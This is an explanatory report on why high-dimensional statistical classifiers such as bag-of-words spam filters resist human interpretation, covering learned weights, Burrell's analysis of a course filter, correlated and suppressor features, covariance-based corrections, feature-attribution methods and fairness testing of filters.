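# Why high-dimensional statistical classifiers resist human intuition, and what this means for explaining them

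## How a spam filter scores an email by its words

A statistical classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes using a rule it has learned from examples. Banks use them to score credit applications and spot fraud, and mail services use them to separate spam from legitimate email. Many classifiers measure hundreds or thousands of properties of the input, multiply each measurement by a learned number, add up the products and assign a class based on whether the total passes a cut-off.

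A person reading the same email considers whether it is an advert or a note from a colleague, what the sender wants, and whether the story is plausible. The filter's sum has no terms for these considerations. This mismatch makes it hard to predict or explain what such a classifier will do, even for people who can see every number in it.

### Turning an email into numbers

A spam filter learns from training examples, which are emails that someone has already labelled as spam or legitimate. It represents each email by its features, which are measured properties such as whether the word "money" occurs in it. *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) describes the usual arrangement, in which every word in the dictionary has one feature, with the value 1 if the word appears in the email and 0 if it does not.

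Each feature is one dimension. With two features, every email would be a point on a flat sheet, and with three, a point in a room. A dictionary of 100,000 words gives 100,000 dimensions and, as Domingos points out, 2^100,000 possible inputs. Any collection of training emails covers only a tiny fraction of these inputs, so the learned rule has to work on combinations of words that never occurred in training. "High-dimensional" means having so many features, typically hundreds or more, that nobody can keep them all in mind or plot them.

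A bag of words is a record of which words occur in a text, or how often, without their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" therefore have the same bag of words. Ignoring word order often does little harm when sorting mail, because spam and ordinary correspondence tend to use different vocabularies.

A spam filter can also use features other than words. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes one of the first learning spam filters, which had features for the type of internet domain the sender used and for the time of day the message arrived, because most junk mail came at night. These features enter the arithmetic in the same way as words.

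### The weighted sum

The filter holds one learned number for each feature, called its weight. For a given email, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value in that email. The score is the sum of all the contributions plus a constant:

score = b + Σ w_j x_j

Here x_j is the value of feature j, w_j is its weight, b is the constant, and Σ means "add up over all features". The filter decides whether the email is spam by which side of a threshold the score falls on. A classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the features is called a linear classifier.

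A toy filter with five words illustrates all of this. Each feature is 1 if its word is in the email and 0 if it isn't, and the filter labels an email spam if its score is above the threshold of zero.

| | Weight | Contribution in "Please send money" | Contribution in "Please send money, thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| money | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| please | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
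| thanks | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| meeting | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| constant | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **score** | | **+0.6** | **−0.1** |

"Send" is not among the five words, so it adds nothing to the score. The first message scores 0.6 and goes to the spam folder, while the second scores −0.1 and reaches the inbox. A reader would see the same request in both, with one worded slightly more politely. "Please don't send money" asks for the opposite but also scores 0.6, because "don't" has no weight either.

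Many filters turn the score into a probability with the logistic function:

probability of spam = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

where e is the constant 2.718… A score of zero gives a probability of one half. Large positive scores give probabilities close to 1, and large negative scores give probabilities close to 0. For "Please send money", e^(−0.6) is about 0.55, and 1 divided by 1.55 is 0.65. With "thanks" added, the probability drops to 0.48. Read in the other direction, the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, that is, of the probability of spam divided by the probability of legitimate mail.

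Adding "thanks" lowers the score of any email that doesn't already contain it by 0.7. Whether this changes the verdict depends on the other words. "Free money, please" scores 1.8, which corresponds to a spam probability of 0.86. "Free money, please, thanks" scores 1.1, a probability of 0.75, so the filter still classifies it as spam.

The threshold can be set above zero. Losing a real letter is worse than seeing one more advert, so Sahami and colleagues classified a message as junk only if its probability of being junk was above 99.9%, which corresponds to a score of about 6.9. The programmer Paul Graham, whose essay made learning filters popular, chose 90%, or a score of about 2.2. The toy filter would block nothing at either threshold, because the highest score its five words can produce is 1.8.

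### Two ways of learning the weights

The toy weights look sensible because someone chose them to look that way. The weights in a real filter come from a calculation, and some of them will surprise anyone who inspects them. Two kinds of calculation matter here.

Naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's own counts in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose "money" occurs in 20% of the spam in the training set and in 10% of the legitimate mail. The odds of finding it are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in spam and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 in legitimate mail. The spam odds are 2.25 times the legitimate-mail odds, and the natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, almost exactly the toy filter's weight for "money". A word equally common in both kinds of mail gets a weight of zero, and a word more common in legitimate mail gets a negative weight. The constant accounts for how common spam is overall and for what the absence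 of words implies.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, justifies this method. It lets the program start with the odds that any email is spam and multiply them by one ratio per word. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the calculation becomes a weighted sum.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate email. This is the "naive" assumption, and it is false of language, since "madam" tends to appear with "dear" and "sir". The method still works fairly well. A simple false assumption can cause less error than a flexible method that has too little data. Domingos reports an experiment on artificial data with 64 features in which the true classes followed a set of if-then rules. With up to 1,000 training examples, naive Bayes still predicted better than a program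 built to learn such rules.

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, used a home-made variant. He counted the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones from his own mail and gave each word a spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99. For a new message his program combined the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from 0.5. (Picking fifteen words afresh for each email means that the filter is not strictly linear, but the combining step is the same sum of logarithms.)

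One of Graham's worked examples is an unusual spam message with strong evidence on both sides. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a probability of 0.99, which contributes +4.6. "Shortest" and "mandatory" each had a probability of 0.047, which contributes −3.0. The seven words on the spam side add up to +21.5, and the eight on the other side add up to −19.3. The total is 2.23, just above the threshold of 2.20, so the filter catches the message. Graham gives the result as a probability of 0.9027. Nobody could have predicted the result from the list of words without doing the sum.

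Graham thought probabilities were a great improvement on filters that award points for suspicious traits, because with a score "no one knows what it means". He was right that counting gives a principled way to set the points. But the probability is only as good as the independence assumption behind it, and naive Bayes tends to count overlapping evidence twice and be overconfident as a result. Sahami and colleagues said they did not trust their filter's probabilities to be very accurate, and they kept the 99.9% threshold because it looked reasonable when they examined the values.

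The other family fits all the weights together. Logistic regression looks for the set of weights that, taken as a whole, gives the highest probability to the correct labels of the training emails. One common procedure starts from arbitrary weights and corrects them one email at a time:

1. Compute the filter's probability of spam for a training email.
2. Subtract it from the correct answer, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail.
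3. Move the constant, and the weight of every word in the email, by a small fraction of that difference.

Suppose "Please send money" was legitimate. The toy filter gave it a 0.65 probability of being spam, so the difference is −0.65. If the program adjusts by one tenth of the difference, the weights of "please" and "money" and the constant each fall by 0.065, and the email's score drops from 0.6 to about 0.4. The program repeats this over the whole training set many times, until the weights barely change.

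The size of each correction depends on the email's total score, which includes the contribution of every word in it. If the weight of "free" already gives a high score to most of the spam that mentions money, little error remains to correct, and the weight of "money" stays small. Jointly fitted weights therefore depend on which other words the filter counts, whereas naive Bayes would give "money" the same weight whether or not the filter counted "free".

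A linear support vector machine also fits its weights jointly, but the aim is to keep the weights small while putting the training emails on the correct side of the threshold with some room to spare. Emails that are well past the threshold on the correct side don't affect the weights. The score is a weighted sum like the others, but it doesn't come with a probability.

All three methods therefore produce a list of weights and a constant. Someone given only these numbers could not tell which method produced them, but would need to know the method to say what any single weight means.

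### From word counts to language models

Through the mid-1990s, according to the history in *Agentic AI* (2026), mail administrators fought bulk mail with improvised keyword rules. Graham began with such rules too. He found that the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam while wrongly catching 1.2% of his legitimate mail, then spent about six months learning how hard it was to catch the rest. In August 2002 he reported in an essay that his statistical filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, though he had trained and tested it only on his own mail. He later told USENIX, the computing association, that he had not invented Bayesian filtering, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. Others soon adopted the approach. The open-source filter SpamBayes appeared in September 2002, and Mozilla added junk-mail classification to its mail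 program while developing version 1.3. From the mid-2000s spammers moved to large networks of hijacked computers, and defenders moved to classifiers trained on mail pooled from many customers. By the early 2010s Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handled so much of the world's email that smaller operators could not train filters to match theirs.

These services now do far more than count words. Microsoft's training material for Defender for Office 365, its email protection for organisations, describes four layers: checks on the connecting server, checks on the sender, filtering of the content, and removal of bad messages after delivery. Word frequency is one of many signals used in the third layer. Chitrakar (2024), in *Microsoft Ignite*, announced that the system now used large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text, to identify attackers' goals, and that this was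 available to all customers. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) described protection that combines signals from infrastructure, behaviour and the context of the message. A later Microsoft notice scheduled a check for prompt injection, which is text in an email meant to instruct the recipient's AI assistant, with a preview from July 2026 and general release that September.

Despite these additions, the last step is still to give each message a score. Microsoft's documentation for administrators describes a "spam confidence level", where 5 or 6 means spam and 7 to 9 means spam with high confidence.

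Google (2023) described Gmail's spam classifier as a Transformer, the type of neural network on which LLMs are built. It reported that a new method of turning text into numbers had raised spam detection by 38% and cut false alarms by 19.4%. The method helps against tricks such as look-alike letters and invisible characters, which defeat a filter that matches whole words. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, added that an LLM trained on spam and phishing was blocking 20% more spam than before, and that a second model evaluated hundreds of threat signals whenever a risky message arrived. Kumaran, in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, lists signals other than the text, including the sender's internet address and domain, proof of the sender's identity, and what users mark as spam.

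Word-counting classifiers remain in use elsewhere, and on some tasks they are about as accurate as large language models (LLMs). *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared a form of naive Bayes that uses single words and word pairs with LLMs given no labelled examples. Naive Bayes sorted news stories into four topics with 89.1% accuracy, and an LLM with 27 billion parameters reached 89.0%. Naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds per text and the LLM more than 13 seconds. The LLM was better at judging whether product reviews were positive, 97.8% to 88.2%, though its training data may have included those reviews. On a less widely circulated set, naive Bayes was more accurate, 81.7% to 73.0%. The study did not test spam filtering.

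The rest of this report uses the bag-of-words filter as its example because it is the simplest case in which the difficulty appears. The filter has one weight per word and no hidden steps, so a patient reader can redo its arithmetic by hand. A Transformer has no fixed weight for each word, because a word's effect depends on the words around it.

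## What inspecting one spam filter's weights revealed

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) went through a filter of this kind weight by weight. She asked why people affected by spam filters, credit scores and similar classifiers so often cannot find out how these systems work, and she distinguished three kinds of opacity.

A classifier can be opaque for three reasons. The first is secrecy. A company keeps its rules secret so that competitors can't copy them, or so that spammers can't use a filter's weights to evade it. The second is a lack of technical skill, since the code may be public but most people cannot read it. The third is a mismatch between how learning programs and people handle information, which remains even when an expert can read the code. A learning program picks the weights that best separate its training examples, over thousands of dimensions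 at once, while people interpret a text through its meaning and keep only a few considerations in mind at a time.

Burrell distinguished secrecy, lack of skill, and the mismatch between high-dimensional classifiers and human reasoning because each problem needs its own remedy. Outside auditors can get past secrecy and teaching can reduce the lack of skill, but neither does much about the mismatch.

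### A filter from a programming course

Burrell took her filter from an exercise in Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. The course's code and data are public and its instructions are written for beginners, so neither secrecy nor lack of skill could explain any difficulty she had.

The course handout, *Programming Exercise 6*, describes how the filter works. A program first cleans each email by removing the headers (the lines giving the sender, route and date) and formatting tags. It replaces every web address with "httpaddr", every number with "number" and every dollar sign with "dollar". Then it reduces words to their stems, so that "discount", "discounts" and "discounting" become one feature. The stems can look odd. For example, "remove" becomes "remov", and "$100" becomes "dollarnumb".

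The dictionary consists of every stem that occurs at least 100 times in the exercise's email corpus, which gives 1,899 yes-or-no features. According to the handout, 10,000 to 50,000 is more usual in practice. A short sample email about the cost of hosting a website contains 45 of the listed stems, so its other 1,854 features are zero. A linear support vector machine trained on 4,000 emails correctly classifies about 98.5% of another 1,000, leaving about 15 errors. The handout does not break these down into missed spam and legitimate emails marked as spam.

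The emails come from a public corpus that SpamAssassin (2002), an open-source filter project, released for testing filters. The whole corpus has 6,047 messages, about 31% of them spam. The developer Justin Mason assembled it from public forums, newsletters and his own correspondence, and much of the legitimate mail comes from discussions among Linux users and programmers. Only 250 of the 4,150 legitimate messages resemble spam in their formatting or phrasing, so the filter's task was fairly easy.

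People in the project knew that such a corpus had limits. In an email reply to the announcement, Quinlan (2002) wrote that nothing could replace several independent collections, and that anyone serious about developing filters could easily build one of 10,000 to 50,000 messages. SpamAssassin (2004) asked contributors in its corpus policy to avoid spam older than six months and legitimate mail older than eighteen months, because both change. Burrell's article appeared fourteen years after the corpus. Her numbers describe a teaching model of one man's mail in 2002, so the particular words should not be generalized to any filter in use today.

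### The heaviest words

The largest weights Burrell reported include "our" (0.50), "click" (0.46), "remov" (0.42) and "visit" (0.37). The last three are easy to understand, because adverts ask people to click on things and visit websites, and often end with an offer to remove the reader from the mailing list.

"Our" is harder to explain, because people don't judge an email to be spam by whether it contains that word. The likeliest explanation is the mix of emails in the corpus. Firms write about "our products" and "our customers", while a programmer asking for help with a sound card rarely needs the word. "Our" would probably separate spam from legitimate mail much less well in an ordinary office, where colleagues often discuss things like "our budget".

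The weights themselves are reproducible. In *Spam Classification*, the blogger gtraskas (2018) repeated the exercise with different software and got weights of 0.50 for "our", 0.47 for "click", 0.42 for "remov" and 0.37 for "visit", with 98.9% accuracy on the test emails. This is expected because fitting a linear support vector machine has a single best solution, so any sound program given the same data and settings will arrive at almost the same weights.

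Even where the weights agree, the meaning of some words is uncertain. The sixth heaviest word in the rerun is "basenumb", with a weight of 0.35. Burrell took it to stand for a number, but in the exercise, a plain number becomes "number" and the product name "EC2" becomes "ecnumb". By the same rule, "basenumb" is probably "base64", a method for encoding email content as plain characters. If so, one of the filter's strongest signs of spam comes from how mail programs package messages, and the reader of the email would normally never see it. "Nbsp", also near the top, is the code for a space in web pages. The cleaning step removes formatting tags but apparently leaves this code, so the feature picks out mail composed as a web page. According to SpamAssassin, the easy legitimate mail in its corpus frequently has no such formatting.

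The course inspects the filter by printing its fifteen largest positive weights. These cover less than 1% of the dictionary and leave out every word that lowers an email's spam score.

### The letter from "Mrs Alice Walton"

Burrell then tried the filter on a scam email from a "Mrs Alice Walton". It was an example of the Nigerian 419 scam, named after the section of Nigeria's criminal code on fraud. In these scams, a stranger promises a share of a fortune, then asks for fees or bank details.

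Anyone who has seen a few of these letters quickly recognises the next one. "Dearest" is too intimate for a stranger, and a search for someone "trust worthy" is a strange way to open a financial proposal. Each cue depends on the others. "Dearest" is suspicious only because a stranger uses it before mentioning a large sum of money, and it would alarm no one in a letter from a grandmother.

The filter also classified the letter as spam, but the words that raised its score were "please", "contact" and the references to money. When Burrell removed "please" and the references to money, the letter passed. A reader would still find it a peculiar letter from a stranger who calls them "dearest". Burrell also tested an email from a friend that had similar markers, and the filter let it through.

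Burrell used only two emails and did the human reading herself, rather than asking a group of people to mark the words that made them suspicious. The contrast between reading by genre and adding up weights therefore rests on her account of how readers think. That account is believable, but the experiment doesn't measure how often the two methods disagree. Hardly any word in this filter weighs more than half a point, so deleting a few words could reverse the verdict on the letter only because its score was already fairly close to the threshold.

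The friend's email raises a practical question for anyone who hopes to predict verdicts by looking over the weights: how can an email full of suspicious words pass? A made-up email with 63 dictionary words shows how. Three of them have a weight of +0.4, about as much as "remov", and the other sixty have a weight of −0.03. With the constant at zero, the score is

3 × 0.4 + 60 × (−0.03) = 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6

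The email passes, although its three most heavily weighted words all point to spam. Someone who reads the words in order of weight sees those three first, then sixty words whose weights seem too small to matter. Together, the sixty outweigh the first three. With only 39 of them, the score would be +0.03 and the filter would block the email.

*Programming Exercise 6* says that an email with words such as "guarantee", "remove", "dollar" and "price" is likely to count as spam. This is probably true of emails in general, but in gtraskas's rerun the weights of those four words add up to 1.40, and 47 words weighted −0.03 each would cancel them. An ordinary email of a few paragraphs could easily contain that many words with small negative weights, and nobody skimming it would think to count them.

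### Handwritten digits

Burrell used a second exercise from the same course, a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, to show the mismatch in a model with hidden steps. *Neural Networks Learning* (gtraskas, 2018) gives the network's dimensions. The training set has 5,000 images of 20 by 20 pixels, so each image has 400 features. The network computes 25 weighted sums of these features and passes each through the logistic function. It then computes ten weighted sums of the 25 results, one for each digit, and picks the digit with the highest output. It has 10,285 learned numbers, including constants.

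Each of the digit-recognition network's 25 intermediate units has one weight per pixel, so a program can print a unit's weights as a picture. Burrell printed these pictures and found nothing that resembled a stroke, whereas a person explaining how to tell digits apart would describe strokes, such as the bar and slanting line of a 7 or the two loops of an 8. When she trained the network again on the same data, she got a different set of pictures.

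Both observations are weaker than they first appear. gtraskas printed the same kind of picture and described the units as rough detectors of "strokes and other patterns". Burrell and gtraskas both judged blurry images by eye, and their disagreement shows how much such judgments can vary. A better check would be to find which images produce a high output from each unit.

The program begins the second training run from random weights, and its 25 units have no fixed order. Reordering the units doesn't change the network's answers, and there are about 1.6 × 10^25 possible orders, so part of the difference between Burrell's two runs may be a different order of the same units. Accuracy on the training images stays within about one percentage point of 95% whatever the random start.

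Even so, the second run creates a problem for explanation, because someone who works out what the seventh unit does has learned about one trained copy of the network and may have to start again after the next training run. The spam filter's weights, by contrast, are stable, as gtraskas's rerun shows. They are still hard to interpret, so unstable training cannot be the source of the mismatch Burrell described.

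### Whether a filter that anyone can compute is opaque

One could object that Burrell mistakes tedium for opacity, since a linear filter is just a table of 1,899 weights and a constant. Anyone with a spreadsheet can list the contributions to an email's score, confirm the verdict and work out which deletions would reverse it. Burrell's own experiment with "please" depended on the filter being this open. The course handout recommends looking at the largest weights "to better understand how the spam classifier works".

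A person can compute the filter's verdict without understanding it. Someone who understands why an email ended up in the spam folder can usually say what put it there and make a fair guess about the next email like it. A list of 63 contributions is complete and correct, but it doesn't enable a reader to do either. Burrell could not have predicted from the weights what would happen to her friend's email without doing the sum. An exercise from École Polytechnique, the French engineering school, also uses 1,899 word features. It includes the question of how to describe spam with very simple rules, such as that an email with a certain number of words from a certain list is spam 95% of the time. The exercise says that deriving such rules from 1,899 dimensions "is not easy".

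The filter hides nothing, as the objection says, so a sender who disputes a verdict can check the arithmetic. But Burrell's claim was about interpretation, which the objection doesn't address. The length of the sum is only part of the difficulty, though Burrell does remark that extra features make a filter harder to debug. A shorter dictionary makes the sum easier to do without making it more like what a reader means by a reason. The toy filter with five words involves almost no arithmetic, and it still gives "Please send money" and "Please don't send money" the same score.

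### What the weight of "Nigeria" leaves open

People familiar with 419 scam emails would expect the word "Nigeria" to count heavily against an email. Burrell found that its weight was −0.0019, which counts very slightly toward classifying an email as legitimate. The weight of "please" is about 140 times as large in magnitude. The small weight for "Nigeria" does not show that the filter treats Nigerian senders like anyone else.

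The feature records whether the word occurs in the body of the email. The exercise discards the headers, so the sender's address is not part of the sum. A trader in Lagos may write about an invoice without mentioning Nigeria, while an American may mention it in a joke about scams.

Other words can also indicate where a sender lives. If legitimate letters from Nigerian businesses mention dollars and say "please" more often than the programmers' mail in the corpus does, those words will more often raise the scores of the businesses' letters. In gtraskas's rerun, "dollar" and "please" together add 0.58 to the score, about 300 times the effect of "Nigeria".

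A weight near zero doesn't show that the word was equally common in spam and legitimate mail. The weights are fitted jointly, so the other words in scam letters may already have been enough to identify them as spam. The corpus may also have contributed, because it includes messages from SpamAssassin's own discussion lists, where people who build filters talk about spam, and some of them may have mentioned Nigerian scams in legitimate emails. Under the 2004 corpus policy, contributors were supposed to leave out such lists because their messages so often look like spam.

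Finding out how a filter treats Nigerian senders requires measuring its false-positive rate, the share of a group's legitimate emails that it blocks. If it blocks 40 of 1,000 legitimate emails from Nigeria and 10 of 1,000 from Ireland, the rates are 4% and 1%, and a legitimate email from Nigeria is four times as likely to be blocked, whatever the weight of "Nigeria". The course's test set could not settle how the filter treats Nigerian senders, because the filter made only about 15 errors on it, counting both blocked legitimate emails and missed spam, and the legitimate mail came from one man's contacts.

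*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) uses political email filtering as an example and recommends comparing balanced accuracy between groups, assuming among other things that all political groups send spam at the same rate. But balanced accuracy combines two kinds of error, blocking legitimate email and missing spam. Suppose half of each group's email is spam. A filter that blocks 10% of one group's legitimate email and misses none of its spam is 95% accurate for that group. If it blocks none of the other group's legitimate email and misses 10% of its spam, it is also 95% accurate for that group. Comparing balanced accuracy would not reveal that only the first group is losing legitimate email.

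Tests of outcomes also work on filters whose weights are secret. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022) examined how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handled campaign emails during the 2020 US election. It found that the sender's political affiliation appeared to affect whether an email was marked as spam, and that the pattern persisted in comparisons between matched groups. The study suggests this could happen without the companies intending it, if some voters mark a campaign's emails as spam and the filter learns to do the same for other voters. The rates at which the filters marked campaign emails as spam are not quite false-positive rates, because people disagree about which campaign emails are spam.

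The dispute has reached regulators. In August 2025 Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, sent Google's parent company, Alphabet, a letter titled *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*. It cited reports that Gmail blocked Republican messages while delivering similar ones from Democrats. Slashdot's *FTC Claims Gmail Filtering Republican Emails Threatens 'American Freedoms'*, quoting Ars Technica, pointed out that a federal judge and the Federal Election Commission had rejected similar complaints before. No single word's weight could prove or refute the allegation, because it concerns which messages arrive.

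Finding a gap between groups does not explain it. Detectors of machine-written text offer a parallel. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors systematically misclassified English texts by non-native speakers as machine-written but classified native speakers' texts correctly. It adds that part of such a gap may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes, such as a formal register or a rigid template, which any author might use.

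The same could be true of spam. A filter might block formal payment requests from Nigerian and Irish exporters equally often, yet block more Nigerian mail overall because such requests make up a larger share of the Nigerian mail in the test. If the gap disappears when the two groups are compared on the same type of letter, the filter has a problem with business letters, and the obvious remedy is to train it on more of them. SpamAssassin's 2004 policy already required legitimate training mail to include commercial messages and business discussions.

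## Why a word's weight cannot be read on its own

The near-zero weight of "Nigeria" may reflect the other words in scam letters, and the weight of any word in the dictionary may likewise depend on the words that appear with it. A jointly fitted weight is how much the score changes when the word appears and every other feature stays the same. This can differ in size, and even in sign, from how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail.

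The main reason a word's weight cannot be read on its own is that some features are correlated, meaning they tend to rise and fall together across inputs. Words in emails are often correlated, as "unsubscribe" and "click" are.

### Two words that always occur together

Suppose a filter has separate features for "dollar" and "dollars", and every training email contains either both words or neither. (The course filter avoids this by reducing both words to one stem.) When an email contains both words, their two weights are added to its score, so any two weights that add up to 0.8 give it the same score.

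| Weight of "dollar" | Weight of "dollars" | Sum | Sum of squares | Sum of sizes, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.94 | 1.8 |

All three rows give the same verdict on every training email, so those emails cannot settle which row is right. In the last row, "dollars" looks like a sign of legitimate mail, although it occurs in exactly the same emails as "dollar". Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a weighted sum to numerical data, also has no unique solution when some features are exact weighted sums of others, as Sharma, Liu and colleagues note in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026).

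Training programs usually break such ties by adding a penalty for large weights to the error they minimize. A squared penalty is the sum of the squares of the weights. For a fixed sum of weights, this penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so training selects (0.4, 0.4). The support vector machine in the course exercise uses this kind of penalty.

An absolute penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs. It rules out (1.3, −0.5) but is the same for (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0), so which of those two the program returns depends on details such as which word it processes first. Real words are rarely exact duplicates. When one of two near-duplicates fits the training emails slightly better, an absolute penalty tends to give that word most of the weight and often leaves the other at exactly zero. Using an absolute penalty is a common way to get a sparse model, in which most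 weights are exactly zero.

Someone reading the weights would draw different conclusions under the two penalties. If ten words always occur together and have a combined weight of 0.8, the squared penalty gives each word 0.08, and none of them appears among the fifteen heaviest words that the course exercise prints. The absolute penalty may give one word 0.8 and the other nine zero, which wrongly suggests that those nine are unrelated to spam.

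Naive Bayes scores each word separately, so it gives every duplicate full weight. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and "dollar" and "dollars" both occur in 20% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, always together. The odds that an email with both words is spam are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Naive Bayes doubles the odds once for each word and arrives at 4 to 1, or 80%. With ten such words it would reach 1,024 to 1, just above the 99.9% threshold that Sahami and colleagues set, although the actual probability would still be 67%.

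Each naive Bayes weight describes its own word's link with spam in the training mail, so a reader can interpret it alone, but the weights add up to the wrong total. Joint fitting corrects the total by adjusting the individual weights, so a reader can no longer interpret each one alone.

### A feature that helps without being linked to spam

Duplicate features split a weight that would be justified for at least one of them. Fitting all the features together can also give a large weight to a feature that has no link with spam.

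Suppose every email contains one money word per paragraph, such as "price" or "pay", and each spam email contains two extra in total. The filter's two features are the number of money words (x1) and the number of paragraphs (x2).

| | Money words (x1) | Paragraphs (x2) | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short spam | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Long spam | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Short legitimate email | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long legitimate email | 4 | 4 | 0 |

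The number of money words alone can't separate the spam from the legitimate emails, because the long legitimate email has more of them than the short spam. Length alone can't either, because each class has one short email and one long one. But the number of money words minus the length is 2 for both spam emails and 0 for both legitimate ones. A filter that gives money words a weight of 1 and length a weight of −1, with a threshold of 1, therefore classifies all four correctly.

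A feature like length is called a suppressor. It carries no information about the class by itself, but it improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the general case. One measurement is x1 = s + d, where s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance, and another is x2 = d. Then x1 − x2 = s, so the weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly. In the emails above, s is 2 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and d is the number of paragraphs.

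In brain imaging, one channel may record a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. A classifier gives the two channels weights of equal size. A researcher who read the weights as a map of brain activity would place the signal at both channels, and a surgeon who relied on that map might cut in the wrong place.

The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes have different averages on x1 and identical averages on x2, and the noise in the two features is correlated. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x1 and 0.04 for x2. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by combining them, with x2 weighted twice as heavily as x1.

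Spam filters may well contain suppressors. A long email contains more words of every kind, including words that sound like advertising, so it would help to subtract something from the spam score for length. In a bag of words with no feature for length, many neutral words with small negative weights could together lower the score of long emails, much like the sixty words weighted −0.03 in the made-up email that passed the filter. This is a guess, and we cannot confirm it from the list of weights.

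### Correcting the weights with the covariance

Haufe and colleagues also proposed a remedy for linear models that uses the covariances between features. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together, and a feature's covariance with itself is its variance. To get a feature's corrected value, one multiplies each weight in the model by the covariance between that weight's feature and the feature in question, then adds the products. In matrix notation, a is proportional to Σw, where a is the list of corrected values, w is the list of weights and Σ is the table of covariances.

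In the four emails, money words have a variance of 3.25, paragraphs have a variance of 2.25, and the covariance between them is also 2.25. The corrected values are

money words: 3.25 × 1 + 2.25 × (−1) = 1

paragraphs: 2.25 × 1 + 2.25 × (−1) = 0

The correction gives zero for length because it amounts to computing each feature's covariance with the score, and these emails score the same whether they are short or long. It also gives zero for x2 in the example where the suppressor had twice the weight. If the features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, the corrected values would be proportional to the raw weights, and one could read the weights directly.

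For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the corrected values are proportional to each feature's covariance with the correct label. Anyone can compute that without training a classifier, so the values may seem to have little to do with the model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, answer that the calculation should use the model's output, because using the correct label would explain the task instead of the model. This matters for a badly trained filter, whose scores can rise with a word that has no link with spam. Even so, the corrected values describe only which words go with a high score, not how the filter computes it.

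Brain researchers now routinely use the correction, though with some caution. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* reports only the size of the corrected values, on the grounds that penalties and correlations between sources can still affect their signs.

### Explanation methods that inherit the problem

Many programs explain a classifier by feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its part in one verdict. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that most of the popular attribution methods they examined do not detect suppressors.

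They used a problem with two features, in which x1 contains the class plus noise and x2 contains only noise. If c is the correlation between the two noises, and s1 and s2 are their standard deviations, the best possible classifier gives x2 a weight of −c·s1/s2 for every 1 it gives x1. With a correlation of 0.8 and their example variances of 0.8 and 0.5, this weight is −1.01, so the feature that contains only noise gets a weight about as large in size as the one that contains the class. They then derived a formula for what each explanation method would return.

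For a linear classifier, several explanation methods just return the weights. LIME explains a verdict by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input, and the best linear approximation of a linear model is that same model. SHAP divides a verdict among the features using a rule from game theory. In this problem, it gives each feature its contribution, which is the weight times the feature's value. Permutation importance measures how much worse the predictions get when one feature's values are shuffled among the inputs. Shuffling the suppressor makes them worse, so it also gets a positive importance. A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have changed the verdict, and the smallest such change always involves the suppressor too.

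The covariance correction and a few other methods gave the suppressor exactly zero. Two of the others average the model's output over all inputs that share a given value of the feature. All the methods that gave zero use the correlations in the data, whereas the methods that fail mostly use the model alone. But using the correlations is not enough, since a version of SHAP designed to account for them still gave the suppressor a non-zero value.

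The proofs cover a linear rule with two features, one of which is a suppressor with no link to the class. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the class, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that a feature with non-zero importance must be linked to it. How often the assumption fails in practice is an empirical question.

Gjølbye and colleagues later proposed PatternLocal, which applies the covariance correction to a linear approximation of a non-linear model around one input. On synthetic images in which they knew the relevant pixels, it assigned less importance to irrelevant pixels than the other methods they tested. It needs representative training data, with enough of it near the input being explained.

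Before training their models, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, applied five transformations that reduce or remove correlations between pixels. They then tested sixteen explanation methods. Three of the transformations brought average performance nearly up to the level for images with uncorrelated backgrounds, but the gains varied a lot between explanation methods and between types of model. For a spam filter, this approach would have a serious drawback, because "dollar" would become "dollar" adjusted for the other words in the email, a quantity few people could interpret.

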